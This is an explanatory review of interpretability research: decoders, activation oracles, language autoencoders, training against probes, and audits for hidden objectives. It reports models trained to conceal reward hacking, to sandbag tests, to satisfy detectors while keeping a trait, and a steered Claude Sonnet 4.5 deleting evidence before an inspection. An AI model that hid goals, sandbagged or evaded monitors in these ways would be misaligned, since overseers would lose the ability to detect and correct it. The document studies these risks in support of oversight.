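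Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, tried this on Llama 3.1 8B. Their assistant has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder has a dictionary of 32,768 concepts, each of which is a direction in the space of Llama's activations. For each token, it scores every concept and keeps only the 16 highest scores:

$$a'=W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a+b)$$

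Here $a$ is Llama's activations for one token. $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b$ turn them into scores, $\mathrm{TopK}$ sets all but the 16 highest to zero, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns the result into numbers the decoder can use. The decoder is a copy of Llama with some extra trainable weights. It receives $a'$ and a question, but never the original activations. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to pass on concepts useful for many questions.

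To train both parts together, Huang and colleagues cut web text into passages of three short segments. Llama processed the first two, the encoder compressed its activations from the second, and the decoder had to predict the third. Training minimised

$$-\sum_t \log p_D\big(s_t \mid s_{<t},\,E(a)\big)$$

where $s_t$ is a token of the third segment, $s_{<t}$ is the tokens before it in that segment, $E(a)$ is what the encoder passed on, and $p_D$ is the probability that the decoder gave to the right token. The target was the real text, not Llama's own prediction of it, which had worked slightly less well. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumed about its users.

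They compared the assistant with asking Llama itself and with LatentQA, an earlier method that has the same kind of decoder but no encoder, so its decoder reads all of the activations. On questions about a user's age and gender, which the researchers had left out of the question training, the assistant did about as well as LatentQA once it had trained on enough text.

The assistant did better on some kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous information. When a prompt disguised the request as part of a dream, the assistant identified the harmful request 50% of the time, compared with less than 30% for every other method. In another test, the researchers asked Llama for a large prime number and gave it the answer as a secret hint. When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up clever mathematics. The assistant and LatentQA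 were much more likely to reveal the hint.

A person can also inspect the concepts behind an answer. When Llama refused 50 harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but about half of the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts and responsibility. The same description also included full stops and references to future events, which weakens its support for the decoder's answers. A concept that broad might also be active for many harmless requests, and comparing its activity on harmful and harmless requests would show how strong the evidence is.

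Another example has better support. Llama often answers incorrectly when asked whether 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of its answers, and date concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Reading the numbers as dates could explain the error, since 11 September comes after 9 September. Earlier researchers had already found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected it. That intervention showed that Llama's mistake depended on date concepts, while the bottleneck showed only that the decoder had received them.

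### Fish in the frying pan

Activation oracles also answer questions about another model's activations, but they have no bottleneck. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) start with a copy of the model they want to study. They insert activations from the original into the copy's prompt, followed by a question in ordinary English. They train the copy on three kinds of task: answering questions about the original's hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the point the activations came from. Training takes only about 10 hours on one high-end chip for a model with 8 billion weights.

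To check the oracles' answers, Karvonen and colleagues used models with known secrets. Each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. Oracles matched or beat the best competing method on three of four such tasks. Adding more varied training tasks usually helped. But the oracles often guessed wrong, and they were not trained to express uncertainty.

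*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) gives an example of how wrong a fluent answer can be. A model was working out how many ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan. It had just reached an answer of 20 (the right answer is zero, because they melt) and was about to reconsider how long they had been frying. When asked what the model was uncertain about, an activation oracle answered that it was the exact number of fish in the pond. When asked what alternatives the model was considering, it mentioned the number of eggs laid by two hens. Both answers sound like thoughts about a word problem, so a person who saw only the answers could not tell that they were about the wrong one.

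Correct answers can also mislead. Oracles are trained to predict nearby words, so an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that, in which case reading the text would work just as well. Jakkli and colleagues tested for this by giving a model either a complete problem, such as one about a swimming pool, or the same problem with necessary information removed. In both cases, the model then processed the same neutral words, such as "That means we only need to". If the oracle was reading the model's internal state, its answers about whether information was missing should have differed, but they were the same in 53 of 54 cases. However, the activations for those few words may not have contained the information. A probe might have shown whether they did.

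Oracles have since improved. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, trained them on questions about a model's own reasoning that were hard to answer from the nearby text. With some other changes, this raised the average score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. They also suggested asking the oracle the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if it comes up at least eight times. For secret words, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but kept only 19.4% of the cases. Out of 1,000 cases, the oracle would give about 183 correct answers instead of 466, and only 11 wrong ones. Agreement protects against random guesses, but not against a consistent bias. In one of the tests by Jakkli and colleagues, an oracle kept predicting that a model was about to output the number 10 for different arithmetic problems.

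Even oracles trained further for particular narrow tasks didn't beat simple linear probes. Bauer and colleagues recommend oracles for complicated open questions, such as why a model changed its answer. The answers to these questions are also the hardest for people to check.

### From activations to English and back

Natural-language autoencoders have a check built into their training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two networks, both based on the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activations. Training minimises the average of

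$$\lVert h-R(V(h))\rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the original activations, $V(h)$ is the text from the verbaliser, and $R$ is the reconstructor. This is the same idea as a sparse autoencoder, with English text in place of the list of features. It needs no labels, and nobody has to think of a question first.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the researchers first train the verbaliser to imitate summaries written by Claude, then discourage it from moving too far from that style. The finished autoencoders recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

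But an explanation can be good enough to reconstruct an activation without describing it well, just as a shelf number identifies a book without describing its plot. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev that used a closely related method. The explanations were enough to pick out the right activations from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

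Two networks that train together might also develop a private code. For example, the verbaliser could write "king" whenever the activations represent a treaty, and the reconstructor could learn to turn "king" back into a treaty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the networks probably weren't relying on odd wording. But this test wouldn't catch the code in the example, because a paraphrase or translation would still refer to a king. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) looked for such codes in artificial settings where the truth was known, and found that pairs of networks trained together consistently came to depend on false statements.

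Explanations from real autoencoders contain false statements. One explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad claims about a text's theme were more often correct than specific ones, and that true claims were more likely to recur in the explanations for neighbouring words. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to test any single claim reliably.

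The researchers could test some claims by intervention. When Claude writes the couplet about grabbing a carrot, the explanation at the end of the first line mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", edited related words to match, and ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor. They then used the difference between the two results as a steering vector, and about half the time Claude ended the couplet with the new rhyme.

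Another test is more convincing because the edit didn't mention the desired answer. A user asked Claude for an odd number, but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the explanation so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. Steering with the difference between the original and edited explanations made Claude give odd numbers more often. But the behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

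These methods take far more computing power than a probe. The main stage of training an autoencoder for a model with 27 billion weights took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation vector, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about 5 million tokens. Developers may not have to train a new autoencoder for every version of a model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, reused autoencoders on lightly retrained versions of four models. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest of the four, which is a reason for caution about even larger models.

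### Does the understanding reach people?

Steinhardt expects that a large enough assistant, given enough data, would come to understand the whole model. Even then, people would receive only what gets through the bottleneck. In the most complicated jailbreak that Huang and colleagues tested, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success. The information was in Llama's activations and the decoder could use it, but it did not fit into the 16 concepts per token that a person could inspect. More training reduced this problem, though the readability of the concepts began to level off after about 100 million tokens of text.

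More training also has mixed effects on natural-language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations became more informative, sometimes only slightly, but the writing got worse and the rate of false claims stayed about the same. On one classification test, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that in smaller open models, unsupported details became more common as the explanations became better at predicting behaviour. A modified method, which trains on the range of activations that would fit a description, slowed this increase. More training can therefore make an explanation more useful to another program but less reliable for a person reading it.

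Steinhardt suggests rewarding assistants for how well people perform with their help, possibly using another language model in place of the person. That would address the right problem, but an explanation might easily help the model even if no person could follow it. Most tests of these assistants already use language models as judges.

In at least one case, an explanation helped researchers find a problem in a model's training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The autoencoder's explanations suggested that Claude had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, even before the message mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated some of the training prompts into English and left the answers in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. The explanation only had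 to suggest where to look, because the evidence came from the data. A false lead would have wasted some time, but it wouldn't have led anyone to trust a bad model.

In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez wants to judge explanations by how useful they are to experts outside AI. Suppose a model recommends against surgery, and a doctor asks why. An AI agent would form hypotheses, find the parts of the model responsible, test what they do, and report the result in medical terms. If the doctor objected that the model had taken the patient's hair colour into account, the agent would change the model's weights to stop this and check the result. The agenda's eight research questions cover this process from the first hypothesis to the final check, along with hallucinations and robustness.

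To test whether the explanations work, Barez would give them to experts along with predictions that have known errors, and count how many errors the experts catch. For comparison, other experts would get no explanation, the model's own account of its reasoning, or a saliency map. Barez would also measure how quickly experts find the errors and how often they reject correct predictions. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this application-grounded evaluation. It would show directly whether the explanations help people, but so far it is only a proposal.

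Doctors might catch errors without understanding the model, because even a false explanation could make them look twice. Barez therefore also proposes to check explanations by intervening on the model. Experts can also be wrong. In one of the agenda's examples, a patient with a cough and shortness of breath has just taken a long flight. The model diagnoses a lung infection, and the explanation shows that it gave too little weight to jet lag. But breathlessness after a long flight can also be a sign of a blood clot in the lung, which is an emergency. Barez wants corrections to be permanent, so a doctor who steered the model towards jet lag could make it worse for later patients.

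The final check has a weakness too. In the surgery example, the agent adjusts the model's weights until a network that reads the model's activations answers "no" when asked whether hair colour matters. The agent then asks the same network again to confirm that the correction worked. The second "no" is weak evidence because the agent adjusted the weights to produce that answer. A better test, which requires no interpretability, would be to give the model pairs of patients who differ only in hair colour and see whether its recommendations change.

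## Can interpretability tools be used in training and still be trusted?

If a developer trains a model on the output of an interpretability tool, the tool's next reading is weak evidence, which is also the problem with Barez's final check. Hubinger puts the solution at levels 3 and 6 of his tree, and says researchers must first understand training, at levels 2 and 5. Several teams have since used models' internals in training without waiting for that understanding, so there is now some evidence on whether that order is right.

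Suppose a chatbot flatters users in 40 out of 100 conversations about their business plans, and a probe for flattery fires in 38 of those 40. The developer penalizes the chatbot each time the probe fires, and trains it until the probe fires only twice. As with Hubinger's gold coins, the trait may be gone, or the chatbot may still flatter users in 40 conversations, mostly without setting off the probe. The developer can check for flattery by reading the conversations, but that doesn't work for a trait that doesn't show in a model's replies, such as a hidden aim. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* found that models can learn to satisfy even a highly accurate detector without losing the trait.

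### How structure forms during training

The best-known result at level 2 is still the work on induction heads that Hubinger cited in 2022. *200 COP in MI: Analysing Training Dynamics*, part of Nanda's list of open problems, describes how the researchers devised measures of progress, some for a model's overall behaviour and some for particular heads, and applied them to many models. The results generally held up in models with as many as 13 billion weights.

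Nanda also worked on the small network that learned modular addition. The network first memorised its training examples and then, after much longer training, suddenly began to solve new ones, a change researchers call grokking. Once the researchers knew which algorithm the finished network used, they could measure how well earlier versions did without it. If removing the algorithm hurts a network that still fails on new examples, the algorithm has begun to form before any test score shows it. In this case, the researchers understood the finished model before they understood its training, as the tree predicts for levels 1 and 2.

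Developmental interpretability studies a model's stages of learning. Much of the recent interest in what training does to a model concerns emergent misalignment. Developers often fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a narrower set of examples. If those examples show bad behaviour in one area, such as code with security holes, the model may start to behave badly in unrelated areas. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that in most cases developers could avoid this completely by stopping training early, and the model still kept over 90% of its performance on the task. With reckless medical advice, however, the misalignment appeared early and could not be separated from learning the task. Stopping early requires no interpretability, so it is a baseline that more elaborate methods have to beat.

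Researchers disagree about what fine-tuning changes in these models. One account is that the model takes on a different persona. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) adds that some of the damage may come from forgetting, because further training on unfamiliar data can erase some of what a model learned earlier, including its safety training.

Researchers can also compare a model before and after training, a method called model diffing. Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes one such comparison, of language models before and after they were trained to reason at length. The models differed mainly in a few habits, such as backtracking. The earlier model could already backtrack if someone made it write "wait", but it lacked good rules for when to do so.

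Training data attribution starts from a behaviour and looks for the training examples that caused it. It would suit cases like Claude's Russian replies, where the cause lay in the training data. The DeepMind team considers the area promising and would like simpler methods alongside influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to an output.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, works in the opposite direction. It tries to predict what a model would learn from an example before the model learns it. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* demonstrates this on a text that does simple mathematics in the voice of a pirate. The score for each sparse autoencoder feature is roughly

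$$s_k=\text{average over tokens of } f_k\,(d_k\cdot g)$$

where $f_k$ is how active the feature is, $d_k$ is its direction, and $g$ is the gradient, the direction in which training would push the activations. Besides mathematics and pirate talk, the text would have strengthened features for encouraging language and for transitional phrases beginning with "So". Goodfire calls the technique somewhat hacky, but it is a direct attempt at level 2, because it connects a change in the model to the data that causes it.

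### Taking a concept away, or supplying it

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), by Casademunt and colleagues, removes an unwanted concept from a model's activations while the model learns. The researchers first find a direction that stands for the concept. Throughout fine-tuning, they subtract whatever part of the activations points that way:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot d)\,d$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector and $d$ is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. If $h$ is (3, 4) and $d$ is (1, 0), the model continues with (0, 4), so it has to fit the training examples without using the concept. Nanda, who took part in the work, writes in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that the method "seems to somewhat work".

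*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports stronger results for the same kind of operation. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a model a broad misalignment rate of about 28%. When the researchers removed a small group of directions throughout fine-tuning, the rate was zero, compared with 27.5% when they removed the same number of random directions. The comparison is imperfect because the random directions may have carried less of the model's activity. However, adding the chosen directions to the original model without fine-tuning made it misaligned, which is separate evidence that they matter.

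In the same study, removing these directions from the gradient instead of the activations changed nothing. Goodfire likewise warns that removing a concept from the gradient eventually fails. The likely reason is that a solution that relies on the concept still reduces the training error when the concept is removed only from the gradient, but not when it is removed from the activations.

In preventative steering, researchers extract a steering vector for an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy or hallucination, add it to the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, and remove it when training ends. Because the vector already produces the trait, changing the weights to produce it too would do little more to reduce the training error.

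Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, used this method while teaching a model with 7 billion weights 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. A model has little basis for distinguishing new facts from invented ones, so training it to state new facts may also train it to make things up. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on the facts from about 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. Steering the finished model until it hallucinated no more than before fine-tuning cut its accuracy to 37%. Preventative steering reduced hallucination by the same amount and left accuracy at 79%.

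*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on three models, including the one that Chen and Arditi used, and found it less effective. Even with the strongest hallucination vector, the models' hallucination scores stayed at 70% or above, while the success rate of attacks meant to elicit harmful answers fell by 39 to 85 percentage points. The vector had therefore changed the models' refusals more than the trait it was supposed to suppress. Some of the fall in attack success may have come from undoing damage caused by fine-tuning on examples of hallucination, which appeared to make the models much easier to attack. With sycophancy, the effects on refusal were smaller, and their direction varied between safety benchmarks.

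Tang and colleagues ran each experiment only once. They also added the vector at a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi added it at every layer. Chen and Arditi's facts were true, so a model could learn them without learning to hallucinate, while Tang and colleagues' examples displayed the trait itself. But Chen and Arditi say their original experiments also suppressed traits when the training data displayed them, so the number of layers may matter more than the type of data.

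### Choosing features by what training changed

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, made more use of information about training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give bad financial advice, which also made it misaligned in general, and compared its sparse autoencoder features with those of the original. They then tested the features that had changed most. A feature counted if steering with it made the original model misaligned and steering the other way made the misaligned model behave better. They kept 20 features and fine-tuned the original model again, this time minimising

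$$L+\lambda\sum_k \max\big(0,\;z_k-z_k^{0}\big)^2$$

where $L$ is the error on the task, $z_k$ is the activation of feature $k$ in the model being trained, $z_k^0$ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the version for features that the first fine-tuning had strengthened. For those it had weakened, the subtraction is the other way round. The penalty is zero unless training pushes a feature past its original level in the bad direction.

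The features came from financial advice alone, but penalising them reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of training data. The models still learned the narrow bad behaviour in the data almost as well as before. This was a demanding test because the method had to block the general trait without blocking the narrow behaviour, and it balanced the two better than preventative steering did. Penalising random features, or features chosen only by how much they had changed, worked less well or not at all, so the causal tests were useful.

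When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, the misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. Their evidence suggests that the 20 features did not cover everything in that layer that could lead to misalignment. They compared the newly misaligned model with the original and found more features. After they added these to the list, misalignment stayed lower.

### A probe on a frozen copy

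Goodfire's "intentional design" programme is meant to let developers choose which lessons a model learns from a piece of data. In the pirate example, they would keep the mathematics and discard the accent. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) presents the company's most developed result, which is on hallucination.

The researchers had a stronger model with web search check the claims in answers from Google's Gemma 3 12B, then trained probes on Gemma's activations to imitate those verdicts. One probe finds the claims in a text, and another estimates whether each claim is made up. When the second probe flags a claim, the model in training is shown the claim again and has to maintain, retract or correct it. Further probes score the result, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. These scoring probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the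 original Gemma as it processes the response.

The complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model hallucinating less by itself. Inserting corrections as the model wrote contributed another 35 by making the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 by fixing the claims themselves. The result also depended on generating 32 candidate corrections for each claim and using the probes to help pick the best. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no training, the original Gemma hallucinated roughly 31% less. Much of the benefit therefore came from using the probes to monitor the model, which nobody disputes is possible. The probes did make training far cheaper. Scoring the first 300 steps cost about $3,800 in computing, compared with an estimated $344,000 for the stronger model with web search.

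Prasad and colleagues checked whether the training had spoiled the scoring probes. The probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original model's. The trained model also made as many factual claims per answer as before (about 63), so it had not improved by making fewer claims.

The frozen copy avoids much of the difficulty in the flattery example. During training, the probe reads the original model's activations as that model processes the new model's text, rather than the new model's own activations. The new model can therefore change its score only by writing something different. This suits hallucination because a false claim appears in the text that the original model processes. It would help much less with a hidden aim that left no trace in the text. Prasad and colleagues also acknowledge that their safeguard might fail with more training.

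*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested the riskier arrangement, in which the probes read the model being trained and gradient descent has full information about how to lower their scores. Models trained against fixed probes remained harmful. When the probes were updated after every training step, harmful answers became much less common, and in a second experiment a model became more honest. New probes trained afterwards could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as in the original models.

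However, the models did not learn to refuse. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one of them gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, treating "bomb" as slang for delicious. This response was harmless, but not what a developer would want. The probe had penalised harmful content without specifying what should replace it.

Nanda had named regularly retrained probes as one of the more worrying techniques, because training against them might leave a model with nothing a probe could read. The experiments are evidence against this for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but they don't show what would happen under much longer training, which is Nanda's concern.

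### How much pressure is realistic?

Goodfire argues that many attempts to use interpretability in training fail because they work against gradient descent. Its rule is to avoid doing so, and it reports that the frozen probe kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. Goodfire also says that developers now try to guess every unintended lesson a model might learn from their data, then add more data to counteract it. With intentional design, they would observe each lesson directly and decide whether to keep it.

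The Google DeepMind team, writing about CAFT and preventative steering, thinks all such methods break under enough pressure from gradient descent. It is most optimistic about nudging a model towards one of several solutions that fit the data. Suppose a model can fit its examples narrowly, by giving bad financial advice, with a training error of 0.30, or by becoming malicious in general, with an error of 0.29. A penalty of 0.02 on malice would make the narrow solution better, and evading the penalty would then lower the error by only 0.01. If the narrow solution had an error of 0.50, the penalty would have to exceed 0.21, and evading it would lower the error by 0.21, so the safeguard would have to withstand far more pressure.

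Goodfire and DeepMind both want to work with gradient descent where they can. They disagree more about how far this approach will go. Goodfire hopes eventually to specify complex behaviours and have training reliably produce or remove them. DeepMind expects less, and the relapse that Ustaomeroglu and Qu observed is consistent with that view. No experiment so far has run long enough, on a large enough model, to refute it. DeepMind also points out that developers can often get better data instead, and that using model internals would require large changes to companies' training systems, though one commenter on Nanda's essay estimated that those changes would take a few days.

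Some critics object to any training on a model's internals because they worry it would ruin interpretability as an independent test, the role Amodei has proposed for it. In response, Goodfire proposes using one set of tools for training and another for testing. Sparse autoencoders need little enough compute to run during training, while activation oracles and AI agents could spend much longer examining the finished model. Goodfire concedes that the tools may share assumptions about how models represent things, which would make the test less independent. The success of the new probes in Zurich and Tübingen doesn't settle whether this division would work, because they were the same kind of tool as the old ones.

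Nanda adds that interpretability has not yet been shown to work as a test, and that it would be a mistake to forbid promising research to protect that use. A commenter replied that companies tend to assume a useful technique is safe until somebody shows otherwise. If a method appeared to stop a model from cheating, they would probably use it without checking whether the cheating had only become harder to see. This is a reason to do the research before companies want the method, and Nanda agrees that finding out how dangerous the method is should be a high priority.

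### Did understanding training come first?

This work mostly did not rely on understanding the training process. CAFT and preventative steering need a direction that represents a trait, which researchers can look for in a finished model. Prasad and colleagues say they do not yet understand the mechanisms behind the changes in their model. The team in Zurich and Tübingen kept its probes useful by updating them rather than by understanding each step of gradient descent, which Hubinger had recommended. If level 3 required only a tool that stays useful through one training run, these results would show that the arrow from level 2 to level 3 is wrong.

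Level 3 requires tools that work for most properties of a model's parts, but the successes so far concern a handful of traits in fairly small models. Where the methods fall short, the missing knowledge is often about training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found their features by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, and a second comparison helped when the first found too few. Goodfire says that perhaps its hardest problem is how the meaning of a model's components drifts during training, which could make tools outdated. This supports Hubinger's weaker claim that progress at level 2 speeds up progress at level 3.

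Nobody has tested the step from level 5 to level 6, because nobody has reached either level. Every team chose a trait and measured it on a limited set of prompts, but level 6 requires a guarantee about the whole model. The honesty experiment, for example, used 100 test prompts. If a model lied on one prompt in a thousand, a test of that size would miss the lying about 90% of the time ($0.999^{100}\approx 0.90$).

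## Can interpretability find what a model hides, or show that nothing is hidden?

An auditor needs only one clear sign to find a hidden aim, but showing that a model has none is harder. That is the worst-case problem at level 4 of Hubinger's tree, or level 7 if the model may resist the search. Most experiments test the easier task of finding a hidden aim, using auditing games like the one Olah's team played with an image model.

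### Auditing games

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known exercise of this kind on a language model, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The model's secret objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training in ways its designers didn't intend, and they trained the model to conceal it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it was hiding, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

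Later auditors have reused two techniques from the study that don't involve reading activations. In one, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In the other, it writes the user's next message instead of a reply. A model that has learned to hide information when answering as the assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else.

The game showed that people can find a hidden objective in a model that has one. It had no harmless decoys, so it didn't show what the same teams would have concluded about a model with nothing to hide. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included decoys. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one could, which would make a dangerous model look weak. A team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two that sandbagged on some tests and three harmless ones with odd habits.

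After 160 hours, the investigators had classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and missed one sandbagger. Coin tosses would have classified two or three correctly on average. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the investigators got two right.

Probes for deception did better than reading transcripts. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tests. But they also responded to some of the harmless models' habits, and the investigators found it hard to judge how much to trust the probes. Training each model on a single correct answer to a test question worked best. This restored the sandbagging models to full performance, but it sometimes improved harmless models too. Developers could therefore remove this kind of sandbagging more reliably than they could detect it. The study had only one team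 of investigators and ten models, counting a practice round, so it cannot give reliable error rates.

### Audits by AI agents

People can audit a given model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. One version favoured Russia's interests in discussions of policy, one gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and one grew increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with documents that described it and with conversations that demonstrated it. They also trained every model not to confess, using a weaker method for one set and a stronger method for another, which made 56 models.

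The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any of the ten was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue as raw text. The next two best tools also worked only with the target's inputs and outputs (black-box methods). How much the tools that used internals (white-box methods) helped depended on how the researchers had made the target:

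| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change in success with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Up 6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Weaker | About the same |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

A tool can lower an agent's success rate by distracting it. One tool steered target models towards honesty, but they often admitted to faults they didn't have. The agent followed up these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

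Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped little on average, but they made a large difference in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific legislation. In the version that was easiest to audit, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone. With an SAE, the agent saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 attempts. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools. For the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers, no internal tool helped. Having the model write the user's messages exposed the flattery almost every time, because many of the users it invented said they worked at Anthropic.

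The agent sometimes failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of such tools. The results therefore partly reflect how capable Haiku 4.5 is, and the ranking of the tools could change with a better agent.

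Two other benchmarks help explain when internal tools are useful. *Pando* (2026) used models that explained their decisions truthfully, gave no explanation, or gave a false one. When the explanations were truthful, prompting did at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or false, internal tools could help, but only if they picked out the features that affected the decision, and most didn't. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for clinical settings. All three internal tools helped the auditing agent find biases about race, but steering made it worse at finding biases about age. Without internal tools, the agent succeeded more often on models that mentioned their bias more often (a correlation of 0.79). Internal tools can therefore help most when a model says nothing useful about its reasons, which is also when an auditor has the fewest other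 ways to check those reasons.

All 56 models in *AuditBench* had something to find, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well auditors clear models that have no hidden faults. Suppose one in ten models has a hidden fault, and an audit catches 58% of faults and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes still has about a 4.5% chance of having a hidden fault. On the models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. At that rate, the chance is 8%, only slightly below the 10% before the audit. Real audits would also raise false alarms, and an auditor with ten guesses would not know which was right.

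### Are planted faults like natural ones?

These estimates apply to real models only if faults that arise during ordinary training are about as hard to find as planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect planted faults may be easier to find. They cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, while a fault that developed throughout training might be spread more widely.

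Taylor and colleagues give reasons for expecting the opposite. They trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it. A model that began sandbagging without such training might have to reason about when to do so, and an auditor could look for that reasoning. But it might also adapt to the audit, which their models could not. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so researchers can't adjust results from planted faults by a standard amount.

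Planted faults also differ from faults in commercial models in how much training went into hiding them. One researcher pointed out that companies put far more work into making a commercial chatbot sound friendly than researchers put into their test models. If so, a commercial model's answers may be less informative than a test model's and its internals relatively more informative, and the benchmarks would underrate tools that examine internals.

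### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested the model, which had no deliberately planted fault, on 100 invented scenarios called honeypots. These give a model an opportunity to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 in none. But in more than 80% of them, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the situation looked like a test.

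Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a test of whether the good behaviour depended on this recognition. Researchers chose 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed related to it. Ten were SAE features, such as one that represents fake or suspicious content and had become more active on honeypots during training. The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". The researchers then suppressed each direction in turn while the model worked through the scenarios.

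Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made the model misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios, though for most directions the rate was either zero or between 1% and 5%. The researchers also suppressed ten randomly chosen SAE features with the same strength, and the model never misbehaved. This makes it unlikely that the steering had simply damaged the model.

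In one scenario, the model is an assistant that has been sharing a company's techniques with students, and an upcoming inspection may reveal this. Normally, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete the evidence and said it would be open about the situation. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal direction for being in a test, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. It hadn't mentioned a test when it refused, so recognising the test may have affected its behaviour without appearing in the text.

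The audit gives good evidence that the score of 0% depended partly on the model recognising tests. Realistic scenarios might have shown the same thing, but the researchers were able to show it using the tests they already had. The audit doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave 8% of the time in real use. That figure is the highest of 14 results, and it comes from artificial scenarios in which the researchers had altered the model's activations. Even setting these problems aside, 8 cases out of 100 are consistent with an underlying rate of about 4% to 15%.

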